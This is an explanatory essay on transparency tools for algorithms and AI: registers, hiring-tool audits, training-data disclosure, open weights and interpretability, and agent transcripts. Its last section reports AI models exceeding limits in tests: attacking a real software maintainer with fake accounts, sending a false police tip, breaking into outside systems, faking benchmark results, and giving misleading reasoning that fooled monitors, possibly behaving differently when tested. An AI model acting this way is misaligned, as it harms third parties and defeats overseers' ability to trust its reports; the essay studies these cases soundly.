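| Letters about official decisions should refer to the algorithm involved | 8 |

The study's summary says most respondents found the register clear, easy and reliable, which is difficult to reconcile with the 28 who struggled to read it. The real numbers could be higher because the interviewers did not ask everyone every question. Only four of the 43 sessions were with people interviewed as ordinary citizens. Most of the others were with regulators, academics, campaigners, officials and businesses, who probably found the site easier than most people would. Even so, many respondents could not find the list of algorithms without help. The ministry has since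 changed the site. ICTU did not score anyone's understanding, so nobody knows how many readers would draw a correct conclusion from an entry.

The suggestion about letters came from only eight people, but it may be the most promising idea in the study. Someone who has just been refused benefits has a reason to read about the program that advised on the case and can still appeal, so the letters would be a form of targeted transparency. At present, that person would have to know that the register exists, guess that software was involved and find the right entry.

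In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (August 2026), de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues tested how much experts could work out from a register entry about the use of Avola in an unnamed Dutch city. The researchers mapped the people, software and safeguards mentioned in the register, adding a few details from other public documents. They asked two city officials, two researchers from a municipal ombudsman's office, which investigates residents' complaints, and two staff of campaign groups to correct the map. The officials worked in one three-hour workshop and the other four in another.

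The outsiders mostly added questions. The entry stated that the city had carried out privacy and human-rights assessments, but not who took part, when they took place, or what they found. It described a complaints procedure but didn't make clear how the city handled complaints in practice. One of the ombudsman's researchers said the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power".

De Troya and colleagues then used the maps to work out how a person might wrongly lose benefits:

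1. A government database holds out-of-date information about an applicant.
2. Avola applies the legal rules correctly to the wrong facts and advises refusal.
3. The caseworker trusts the advice, perhaps because disagreeing with it means writing a justification.
4. The applicant complains, and the complaint goes back to the caseworker responsible for the case.
5. Nobody compares complaints across cases, so the city doesn't notice that the same error keeps happening.

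The register's assurance that a human makes the final decision is true at every step, but it would give this applicant little protection. The city also let the researchers read the human-rights assessment. They found no evidence of rights violations, but the answer to the question about how the city measured Avola's errors was that these were "so marginal that no number can be attached". A member of the public who saw only that the city had done an assessment would probably have assumed it was more rigorous.

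The scenario is hypothetical, and the study does not show that Avola has wrongly denied anyone benefits. The study was also very small and included no benefit claimants. Still, the outsiders scrutinise government as part of their jobs, and they could not tell from the entry whether the safeguards worked.

Rotterdam's auditors concluded that it was unclear whom the city's register was meant to inform. De Troya and colleagues report that both the auditors and Nieuwenhuizen (2025), in *Algorithm Registers*, have suggested writing for regulators and watchdogs before citizens. This is sensible, since watchdogs can pass on what they learn, but they need more than a simplified entry. Nieuwenhuizen interviewed 27 people who produce or use the Dutch registers and found that watchdogs and oversight authorities did not consider them useful either. The entries seem too technical for many citizens and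 not detailed enough for experts.

### Whether registering changes the agencies

Defenders of registers have a better argument, which is that to fill in the form, an agency has to find out which algorithms it uses, who is responsible for each, and whether anyone has assessed the risks. This holds even if few people read the registers. Nieuwenhuizen calls the registers a "meaningful box-ticking exercise" for this reason. Lisette Kalshoven, who leads Amsterdam's work on digital rights, told Digital Government that openness pushes an organisation to stay critical of its own systems.

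This is plausible, but the evidence is mostly interviews, often with people who run the registers, and Nieuwenhuizen calls the disciplining effect only a potential one. Utrecht has a public list, yet its auditors found that staff did not always follow the city's rules on algorithms and that departments rarely checked whether their safeguards worked. A difference-in-differences study that used unregistered agencies as the comparison group would be a fairer test.

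In 2021, Rotterdam's auditors reported that a program the city used to detect benefit fraud could discriminate. Some of its variables indirectly selected people by ethnicity, and the city had trained it only on people it had already chosen to reinvestigate, not on all benefit recipients. The city stopped using it immediately. The auditors had looked inside the organisation, and a short public description would probably not have revealed either problem. The city later set up its own algorithm register as part of its response.

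Registers also give journalists and campaigners a place to start. Bits of Freedom (2025), a Dutch digital-rights group, used the national register, news reports and other public documents to study algorithms in the ten largest municipalities. It then requested the impact assessments under freedom of information law, and eight of the ten missed the legal deadline for a decision. Even an entry that says only "DPIA" is useful to a persistent reader, because it identifies a document to request. The British standard also relies on such groups to use the records, and an official quoted by the Open Government Partnership expects civil society organisations and others to "communicate that to the public".

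### New York City's bias audits

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. Under the law, employers that use certain automated tools to screen job candidates must have an independent auditor test the tools for race and sex bias every year. They must post a summary of the numerical results and tell candidates about a tool at least ten business days before using it.

The main number in the summary is the impact ratio:

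impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool selects 40 percent of men and 34 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.34 ÷ 0.40, or 0.85. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The figure is easy to read, but it can hide a lot, because the law lets an auditor combine data from several employers that use the same tool. Here is an invented example:

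| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 200 of 500 | 200 of 500 | 1.00 |
| Employer B | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Combined | 240 of 600 | 220 of 600 | 0.92 |

Employer B could post the combined ratio of 0.92 even though the ratio among its own candidates was 0.50. The posted figure would be accurate, but it would badly mislead a woman who read the summary before applying there.

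Most candidates will not find a summary. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for the documents of 391 employers, much as a job applicant would. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices about the use of a tool, each from under 5 percent of the employers. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, which applies only when a tool substantially assists or replaces a human decision. The city's rules define this narrowly, so an employer that decides its recruiters give enough weight to other factors need not post anything. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell whether an employer that posts nothing has no tool, considers itself exempt, or is ignoring the law.

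The same discretion probably skews the published audits toward good results. Nearly all of them reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools might be that fair, but an employer with a bad result also has a strong reason to stop using the tool or to decide that the law doesn't cover it. The published audits therefore can't show how biased hiring tools are in general.

Enforcement has done little to fill the gap. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found that the city department responsible had received only two complaints in about two years. Three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the right department. The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem, but the state's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. Relying on complaints was always likely to fail, since candidates who never received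 a notice have no way of knowing they have something to complain about.

### Three gaps in training-data disclosure

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The EU's AI Act requires a similar summary for general-purpose models. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies three gaps between such rules and their aims.

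The specification gap is the difference between what a law aims to achieve and the information it requires. AB 2013 requires developers to state whether their training data includes personal information. The answer is likely to be "yes" for every large model, so it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a model learned from their own medical posts on a forum. They would need a way to submit a document and find out whether it was in the training data. Shen and colleagues call this membership access, and no current law requires it.

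Lobbying by those who would have to make the disclosures widened the specification gap. An early version of the bill called for a description of the data, but legislators changed this to a high-level summary after industry groups objected. They also replaced the number of data points with a general range.

AB 2013 leaves an enforcement gap because it gives no agency the job of checking that disclosures exist and are accurate. California's Attorney General could probably sue under a general law on unfair competition, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A frank disclosure about copyrighted books could help authors sue the developer, which could cost it far more than $2,500, so a developer in California may find it cheaper to be vague. In the EU, the European Commission has been able to impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover since August 2026.

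Even a well-funded agency would struggle to check the summaries. Investigators with access only to the finished model can sometimes show that it was trained on a particular text, but they have to know which text to test, so they can't search for everything a developer left out. Food labels are much easier to verify because a laboratory can test the food itself, yet Shen and colleagues cite samples from 1994 in which 48 percent of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The US Food and Drug Administration later gave up random checks.

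The impact gap remains even when a disclosure is accurate. A California legislative committee argued that people needed to know about training data to make informed purchases. In its AB 2013 statement, Google acknowledges that its datasets may include copyrighted material and personal information. A customer who objects has few alternatives, because most large models are trained on as much of the internet as their developers can collect. OpenAI's statement is also brief and general. Anthropic's is the most detailed of the three, but Shen and colleagues judge that none is specific enough to protect personal data or copyright, or to press developers to change.

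Shen and colleagues recommend a standard format, which the EU has and California lacks. A common template would at least show when one company had answered a question that another had avoided. They also recommend designing disclosures for journalists, academics and other intermediaries. But some developers oppose even the present summaries. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has sued to block AB 2013, arguing that it forces companies to reveal trade secrets and that the state has not explained how consumers would benefit. Shen and colleagues make a criticism similar to the second argument, but they want disclosure improved rather than blocked.

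Membership access might ease the trade-off between summaries and raw records. An author could ask whether a particular book is in the training data and get a yes or no, without reading billions of documents or relying on the developer's choice of what to mention. The developer could keep the rest of its data private. But it would still control the answers, so someone with access to the dataset would have to check them. A "no" could also mislead, because the data might contain a close paraphrase or a translation of the book.

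## Downloadable model weights

A developer has much less choice about what to disclose when it releases a model's weights than when it summarises its training data, because outsiders download the model itself. Developers have released hundreds of thousands of models this way without any law requiring it, and researchers have used them to answer questions they could not have answered from a summary or a chatbot's website. But few people have the skills for this work, and researchers needed only a good list of questions for some of the clearest findings about these models.

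### Two terabytes of numbers

In October 2026 the French company Mistral put the trillion weights of its Large 4 model on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). At two bytes each, the weights fill about two terabytes. A person reading one weight a second without stopping would need about 31,700 years to read them all.

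The weights come in tables. The corner of a table from a much smaller model might look like this (the numbers are invented):

```
layer 20, feed-forward table 2      4,096 rows × 14,336 columns

 0.0121   -0.0043    0.0310   ...
-0.0188    0.0006    0.0075   ...
```

This table alone would hold 58.7 million numbers, and its name shows where it fits in the calculation. When the model runs, it turns the user's text into lists of numbers and passes them through one table after another until it has a score for every word that could come next. Training adjusted the weights a little at a time to improve the predictions, so no number has a label linking it to French grammar or Chinese history. Weights have no equivalent of the key line in the contract code that held token buyers' money. Few buyers read that code, but a programmer who did could find the line.

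Anyone with the weights can run the model and test its behaviour, retrain it on new examples, or record what happens inside it as it runs. This requires enough memory to hold the weights, although people often reduce the amount needed by rounding the model's numbers.

| Weights | Memory at two bytes each | Memory at half a byte each |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 35 GB |
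| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 500 GB |

A recent laptop can run a compressed 8-billion-weight model, and free programs let people chat with one without writing any code. Large models need much more expensive hardware. According to LLM Stats, a site that lists models' specifications, the 675-billion-weight predecessor of Mistral's Large 4 runs on a server of Nvidia's H200 or B200 chips. Such a server typically costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reports that Large 4 uses only 49 billion "active" weights for any one piece of text. This makes the model faster but saves little memory, because the next piece may need different weights.

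People without the hardware can pay to use the model on someone else's. Mistral charges 70 cents for each million word-pieces a user sends to Large 4 and $2.10 for each million the model produces. A student can afford to test the model's behaviour at those prices, but can't examine its internal workings just by sending questions and receiving answers.

### What outsiders learned about Chinese censorship

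Chinese rules from 2023 require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and to restrict politically sensitive content. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, asking each question in up to 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused to answer between 10 percent (ChatGLM) and 60 percent (BaiChuan) of the time, with DeepSeek's model at about 36 percent. The five models from elsewhere refused between 0 and 2.8 percent of the time. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so general technical weakness can't fully explain it. Pan and Xu caution that their comparison doesn't prove regulation caused the refusals.

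This study relied on sending questions to the models and reading the answers. Outsiders can do the same with closed models, so they don't need open weights to discover that a model avoids a subject. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) similarly questioned 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models in six languages and found some censorship in all of them, mostly tailored to the provider's home audience.

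They do help to establish where the censorship comes from. A company can train a model to avoid a subject, or it can place a separate filter between the model and its users, and both look much the same on a website. After press reports that DeepSeek's R1 model would not discuss Chinese politics, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, found that the censorship was also present in the version people can download, where no company filter stands in the way. They built their test in four steps:

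1. They collected 1,965 articles that had been deleted from the Chinese internet and used them to define 96 categories of sensitive topics.
2. They gathered questions on these topics from Reddit, Twitter and another AI model.
3. They removed questions that models from other companies also treated as unsafe, such as requests for help with violence.
4. They kept the questions that R1 censored, about 10,030 in all.

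R1 refused outright in 2.7 percent of these cases. In the other 97.3 percent, it skipped its usual visible reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to the Chinese government. A test that counted only refusals would have missed nearly all the censorship in this collection. But Naseh and colleagues kept only the questions that R1 censored, so their figures don't show how often it censors political questions in general.

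Results also depend on the version tested. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested the full R1 through DeepSeek's official service and found little outright refusal, but many answers left out sensitive material that had appeared in the model's reasoning. An earlier study of smaller models derived from R1 found a much higher censorship rate. A newspaper that reports a single rate for "DeepSeek" may therefore be describing a model its readers don't use.

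Retraining can remove some of the censorship and also help measure it. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) used two Qwen models made by the Chinese company Alibaba. They wrote 90 test questions with an answer key of more than 1,500 facts and generated ten answers to each question. An 8-billion-weight model got 26 percent of the facts right more often than it contradicted them. Retraining it on general examples of honesty raised that figure to 73 percent.

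None of the retraining examples concerned the censored subjects, so the extra facts must already have been in the weights. This is strong evidence that the model had been withholding information, and the researchers could not have done the retraining without the weights. The 26 percent is not a fair measure of Qwen's general accuracy, because Casademunt and colleagues picked questions on which another Qwen model did especially badly. No method they tried removed all the false answers.

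A retrained model also needs new tests. The American search company Perplexity retrained a version of R1 to remove its censorship, and the retrained model passed Perplexity's own fixed set of questions. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) searched more widely in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* and found that a compressed copy of the retrained model still refused to discuss some subjects sensitive in China. Compression makes large models affordable to run, so users may be running a version that behaves differently from the one its developer tested.

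### Looking for concepts inside a model

Researchers who examine a model's internals usually start by running text through it and recording its activations, the numbers it calculates along the way, rather than by studying the weights. The simplest way to look for a concept in the activations is a probe, which multiplies each activation by a fixed number and adds up the results. In a toy model with two activations, Republican texts might average (2, 1) and Democratic texts (1, 2). A probe with multipliers of 1 and −1 would then average +1 for Republican texts and −1 for Democratic texts. A real layer has thousands of activations, and software finds the multipliers from labelled examples.

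*The Amplifying Mirror* (2026) used this approach on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. A single direction in one layer predicted partisan identity with an AUC of 0.945, meaning that it would rank a random pair, one from each party, in the right order 94.5 percent of the time. Pushing the activations along that direction as the model wrote reliably flipped its political positions. This step, called steering, matters because a probe can detect something that has no effect on the answer. The final run took more than 50 hours of processor time, and developing the method took over 1,000.

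A probe can also be highly accurate without having found anything meaningful, because with thousands of activations and only a few hundred examples, software can usually find multipliers that fit any labels. *How Alignment Routes* (2026) reports that probes for politically sensitive content reached 100 percent accuracy, but so did probes trained on randomly shuffled labels. When the researchers tested both kinds on a political category left out of training, the probes trained on the real labels stayed between 91 and 100 percent accurate, while those trained on shuffled labels did no better than chance.

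The same paper shows that a valid probe may reveal little about behaviour. Probes for sensitive content were at least 93.8 percent accurate in four models, yet two of those models responded to such content in opposite ways. Qwen2.5-7B produced propaganda in 94 percent of the cases reviewed, while GLM-4-9B gave accurate answers in 88 percent.

A probe finds only concepts that somebody thought to look for. Another method builds a dictionary of patterns first and works out their meaning afterwards. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, used it to compare pairs of models:

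1. They ran the same text through both models and recorded 100 million pairs of activations from the middle layers.
2. They trained a separate program to rebuild each set of activations by adding together a few patterns from a dictionary of 131,072. In symbols, *x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …, where *x* is the set of activations, each *d* is a pattern and each *f* is its strength. Only about 200 strengths were above zero at a time.
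3. They reserved some patterns for one model and some for the other, so that differences between the two would stand out.
4. They used AI to propose a label for each pattern.
5. They strengthened or weakened a pattern and checked whether the model's answers changed as the label predicted.

Researchers found patterns in three models that they had not told the software to look for. In Qwen3-8B, changing the strength of a pattern for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party turned censorship on and off. In Llama, strengthening a pattern for American exceptionalism made the model assert American superiority, but weakening it had no interpretable effect. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, a pattern controlled whether the model refused to reproduce copyrighted text.

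The results are impressive, and the steering tests make them more convincing than labels alone would. But in tests on artificial data, where Jiralerspong and Bricken knew the right answers, the method that found more real differences generally also reported more false ones. Casademunt and colleagues tried a similar dictionary on Qwen and got little from it, because most patterns followed particular words. This approach is best at suggesting explanations that researchers can then test, and it doesn't fully explain why a model produced an answer. The models in these studies are also small. Large 4 has 125 times as many weights as a model with 8 billion, and Casademunt and colleagues limited their work on internals to models that fit on one graphics processor.

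### Who downloads and uses models

In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from Hugging Face between 2020 and 2025. Download counts can overstate how many people use a model. One popular program, for example, fetches the same small, outdated model whenever its developers run automatic tests. Longpre and colleagues reduced this problem by counting each user once a day per model. Download counts can also understate the number of users, since a company can download a model once and serve it to millions of customers.

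Most downloads are of models small enough to run on ordinary hardware. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading language models and found that those with under 10 billion weights accounted for about 75 percent of downloads. Many people get their copies from groups that compress and repackage models. One of these, lmstudio-community, accounted for 16.4 percent of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025. Repackaged models are much easier to open and run, but they come without conclusions about what the models do.

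Research papers give a better picture of use because they describe what researchers did. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, identified the models used in 74,029 papers on language technology. Since 2023, 53.6 percent of papers have used at least one open-weight model, and the median size of these models was 8 billion weights. A few institutions did much of the work with models above 70 billion weights, and researchers in richer countries used open weights more. Dong and colleagues suggest that hardware is part of the reason, because researchers can use paid services without owning any.

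Open weights are common in other sciences too. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million articles and found 157,446 that used language models. Among papers from the first half of 2026 that used only one model family, 44 percent used an open-weight family. Much of the recent growth came from Qwen and other Chinese models, which researchers at Chinese institutions used far more than researchers elsewhere did. Dunivin therefore warns against interpreting the trend as a general turn towards open science. Cost, language and availability may matter more to researchers than being able to inspect a model.

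Most of these scientists probably never looked inside the model they used. A biologist who uses Qwen to sort abstracts learns something about the abstracts, and perhaps a little about Qwen's reliability. The number of people who study models' internals is far smaller than any of these counts, and other readers depend on the papers those people write, along with simpler tests of behaviour.

### What the weights leave out

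A model's weights don't include the text the model was trained on. According to the European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* page, Mistral released that model's weights but no information about its training data. Longpre and colleagues found that models with disclosed, available training data accounted for 79.3 percent of downloads in 2022 but only 39 percent in 2025. Without the data, researchers can show that a model favours one side of an argument, but they will struggle to tell whether the developer intended this or the model picked it up from the web.

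The weights also leave out the product built around the model. A chatbot's operator adds hidden instructions, filters, search results and rules for suspending accounts, and can change any of them at any time. In manual tests, Pan and Xu saw Chinese services end whole conversations as well as refuse single questions. Baidu's Ernie Bot sometimes told the user to change the subject and then erased the exchange. Someone who ran only the model would not see this, so a test that finds no problems in the downloaded weights is weak evidence of what the company's customers experience.

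One finding that did reach the general press depended on open training data. For a study of China's media published in *Nature*, researchers identified more than three million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, a public collection of web text that developers use to train language models. Fortune (2026) explained how Chinese propaganda gets into training data and why the effects might reach American models. It also warned that the evidence didn't show that Beijing had deliberately manipulated those models. Readers who took in this warning gained mediated understanding, but any who came away believing only that China had tampered with ChatGPT were worse informed than before.

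### Fully open models and OLMoTrace

A few developers publish the training data and code along with the weights. The best known is the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit that makes the Olmo and Tulu models. Researchers can check their methods on such a model because they know how it was trained. Rager and colleagues tested their method on Tulu 3 before using it to search for forbidden subjects in R1. Tulu 3's published training data covers 36 topics the model should refuse. The method found about 83 percent of them, compared with 77 percent found by asking the model directly. No such list exists for R1, so nobody knows what share of its forbidden subjects the search missed.

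Ai2 has also tried to make training data useful to people who can't program. In 2025 it launched OLMoTrace, a tool that works inside an ordinary chat page. After the model answers a question, the user can press a button to search the training data for passages that match the answer word for word. The tool highlights the longer and more distinctive matches and shows the documents they appear in. A user who doubts a date in the answer can see within seconds whether the same words appeared on a web page in the training data.

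This is much closer to targeted transparency than a two-terabyte download is, because the record appears when the user already has a question about the answer. It also comes close to membership access, because an author can paste a sentence from a book into the chat, ask the model to repeat it, and look for a match. Failing to find one doesn't prove the book is absent from the training data.

A match can still mislead users. If a user asks about a bridge in their town and the model replies that "the bridge opened in 1932", the tool might find those exact words on a page about Sydney Harbour Bridge. That page would not support the answer, and the match would not prove that the model got its answer there. The user has to open the document and notice that it describes a different bridge. A short quiz could measure how many users do.

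OLMoTrace also works only for models whose training data is open, and few people use those. Lambert and Brand counted 14.8 million downloads of Ai2's models between August 2025 and March 2026, compared with more than 600 million for Qwen. Someone who wants to know why ChatGPT gave a particular answer can't use OLMoTrace to find out.

### Reasons to publish weights besides understanding

Open weights would have benefits even if they didn't help anyone understand a model better. They can make organisations more independent. Mistral promotes Large 4 mainly for coding and cybersecurity, but it also points out that organisations with the weights can run the model on their own computers and adapt it to their needs. Open weights can also increase competition. Large 3's licence allows any company to sell access to the model, although Franzen reported that Mistral planned a licence of its own for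 Large 4. The main drawback is that a developer can't take weights back or control how people misuse them.

For scientists, the strongest argument for downloadable weights is replication. Dong and colleagues found that 34.3 percent of papers using closed models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic relied on at least one that the company had since shut down. In 1,348 papers, all of those closed models had been shut down, so nobody can rerun the experiments through an official service. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) advises researchers to use open weights whenever they can and to justify any closed model they use. Mistral deprecated Large 3 on 31 October 2026, less than a year after releasing it, but anyone who kept a copy of the weights can still repeat an experiment on it.

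## Published records of what AI agents did

Unlike a model's weights, a transcript records what an agent did on a particular occasion. Transcripts also look easier to read than weights or contract code, because much of the text is ordinary English and the agent often explains its actions. However, these explanations have misled even the company that built the agent.

### A short transcript

In this invented example, which is far shorter than most real ones, an office worker has asked an agent to book a flight:

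```
task        Book the cheapest direct flight to Lisbon on 12 May.
            Pay with the company card.
reasoning   I should compare prices before booking.
tool call   search flights: Lisbon, 12 May, direct only
result      airline A   £142
            airline B   £118
            airline C   error: no response
reasoning   Airline B is the cheapest.
tool call   list saved cards
result      card 1: Visa ending 3305
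            card 2: Visa ending 9020
tool call   book airline B with card 1
result      status: confirmed
report      Booked the cheapest direct flight (£118) on the company card.
```

Airline C never returned a price, so B may not have been the cheapest. The transcript also doesn't show which card belongs to the company. The agent may have used the first one on the list, and a reader would need the company's bank records to check whether it was the right one. A hurried reader would probably rely on the transcript's last line and miss both problems.

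Even the word "confirmed" in this transcript doesn't establish that the agent booked a real seat to Lisbon. Developers often test agents on imitation websites that return the same message as real ones, so the transcript would look identical either way. A tamper-evident log would preserve the unsupported last line with the rest of the transcript.

### What written reasoning leaves out

The reasoning lines may leave out whatever determined the agent's action, even though they seem to explain it. A model produces them the same way as the rest of its text. One of the best measurements of this problem followed an incident in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

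AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with a connection to the real internet. The model tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. In its reasoning, the model called the people it targeted "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether this explanation accounted for the attack:

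1. They went back to the point where the model was about to submit the code, and produced a summary of its work so far. Agents routinely continue long tasks from such summaries.
2. They edited the summary to add up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise.
3. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while other software imitated the internet so that nobody could come to harm.
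4. They separately asked the model whether the attack would harm a real person and whether the exercise allowed it.

After about four edits, the model usually answered that the attack was harmful and out of bounds. With all 16 edits, it still attacked in every run the researchers observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

If the model had attacked because it treated the maintainer as a fictional character, evidence that the maintainer was real should have made attacks rarer. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that the model was treating the situation as a game, an explanation that a reader of the original transcript might have accepted.

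Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 percent of runs that included an attack contained any written reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

One weakness of the experiment is that it was itself a simulation, and a model that suspected this might have had a reason to carry on that it didn't write down. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, out of these results because it recognised the simulation too often. The wording of the question also mattered. Six of the seven models often attacked despite saying that an attack would cause harm, but when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between answer and action was clear in only three.

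Lay readers would also struggle to judge the reasons a model does give. Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants. A programmer would know that human developers who use these assistants keep such files too, but most other people would probably mistake the inference for expertise.

### 2.5 billion tokens of agent logs

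Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, released one of the largest open collections of transcripts. They ran agents 21,730 times, using nine models on nine benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The tasks covered coding, web browsing, science and customer service, and the runs cost about $40,000. The published logs contain about 2.5 billion tokens, the word-pieces that models read and write. At a typical three quarters of a word per token, one person reading them all would need:

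- 2.5 billion × 0.75 = about 1.9 billion words
- at 250 words a minute, about 125,000 hours
- at 2,000 working hours a year, about 62 years

The average run is about 86,000 words, roughly the length of a novel. Much of this is probably repetition, because agents usually send earlier text back to the model at each step, but a reader would have to learn which parts to skip.

Kapoor and colleagues instead used Docent, a program in which language models search transcripts for behaviour that a researcher describes. They applied it to 2,184 transcripts from four benchmarks, about a tenth of the total, and found several things that the scores did not show.

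| What the score showed | What the transcripts showed |
|---|---|
| A correct answer | In eight cases, the agent had looked up the benchmark's published answer |
| A passed test | Some agents had written in a plausible result instead of calculating it |
| A failed task | Some agents had done something harmful, such as booking a flight with the wrong credit card |
| A customer-service result | One agent's worked examples included questions from the test itself |

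An agent that declines to answer and one that leaks a customer's card details both score zero on a benchmark. Anyone choosing an agent to book business travel would want to know the difference, but the score doesn't show it. Log analysis by Kapoor and colleagues also revealed leaked test questions, which came from the benchmark's official files. They had already spent about $1,000 on the affected runs and discarded the results.

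A reader of the transcripts could also judge an agent too harshly. On two of the science benchmarks, agents had at least one failed tool call in almost every run, even when they succeeded at the task, so Airline C's error in the flight example would be unremarkable. In roughly 40 percent of failed tasks on three benchmarks, the agent had run into an obstacle in its environment, such as a crashing browser.

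Kapoor and colleagues checked a sample of the transcripts that Docent flagged. This tests how often Docent's flags are correct but gives little information about how many cases it may have missed. The eight looked-up answers are therefore better evidence that agents take this shortcut than of how often they do.

### Logs their owners had not read

Companies that run AI agents have the transcripts, but can still take months to discover what is in them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes Claude models submitting sensitive forms on real websites and working around restrictions on data.

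On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it came to a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the form for tips. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" in the area, although the page contained no description of the killer.

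The model's instructions make a deliberate attempt to mislead detectives less likely than it might seem from the tip alone. They prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms. The tip was still false, and anyone assessing fault would need both the instructions and the form.

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it. The police described a two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip, which they called "unacceptable". Anthropic considers the real-world impact of these cases minimal, but it has turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that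 its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

The owner of a log can easily miss something serious in it, as Anthropic did in an earlier search. In July, it scanned about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and reported three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems. The scan overlooked a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found them in August while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

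Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. This is only partly reassuring, because the result depends on how well Claude reads transcripts of other Claude models and does not cover milder cases like the false tip.

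According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems on 28 July, so this incident was not discovered by reading transcripts either. The investigation found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. AISI then searched around 40,000 older transcripts, with close to four million messages, for similar behaviour it had missed, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

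### Two accounts of the July incident

AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of the incident on 23 October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that unsanctioned actions affected real people and organisations in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs. AISI (2026) focuses on the most serious run. Its researchers favour the explanation that the model engaged in "motivated reasoning", wrongly concluding that its approach was acceptable instead of weighing the evidence properly.

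AISI could not tell this from the transcript alone. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that in August, AISI's researchers were still unsure when the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world. Most of the progress since then came from rerunning the model with edited evidence.

Anthropic had already corrected its interpretation of the incidents it found in July. It first reported that Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. In September it concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards that belief, and regretted making strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". A monitoring program that reads models' reasoning would have missed the worst of these incidents, because the reasoning misled it too. Anthropic at first took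 Claude's reasoning at face value even though it had the complete logs, the model and expert staff, and a lay reader would probably do the same.

Both October accounts describe Mythos 5 as the most aggressive model tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they differ on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because the models were aware of being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues think awareness of testing may partly explain the improvement in Claude Opus 5.5, which wrote more often that somebody might be evaluating its conduct. In Anthropic's September analysis, adding exercises in good conduct to a model's training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test, which supports the training explanation.

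Both explanations could be partly right, but they have different implications for safety. Better training should also improve a model's behaviour in real use, whereas a model that behaves well because it has noticed a test might not behave well elsewhere. Test transcripts can't easily show how much each explanation contributes, because either could explain why a model writes that it may be in a test and then declines to attack.

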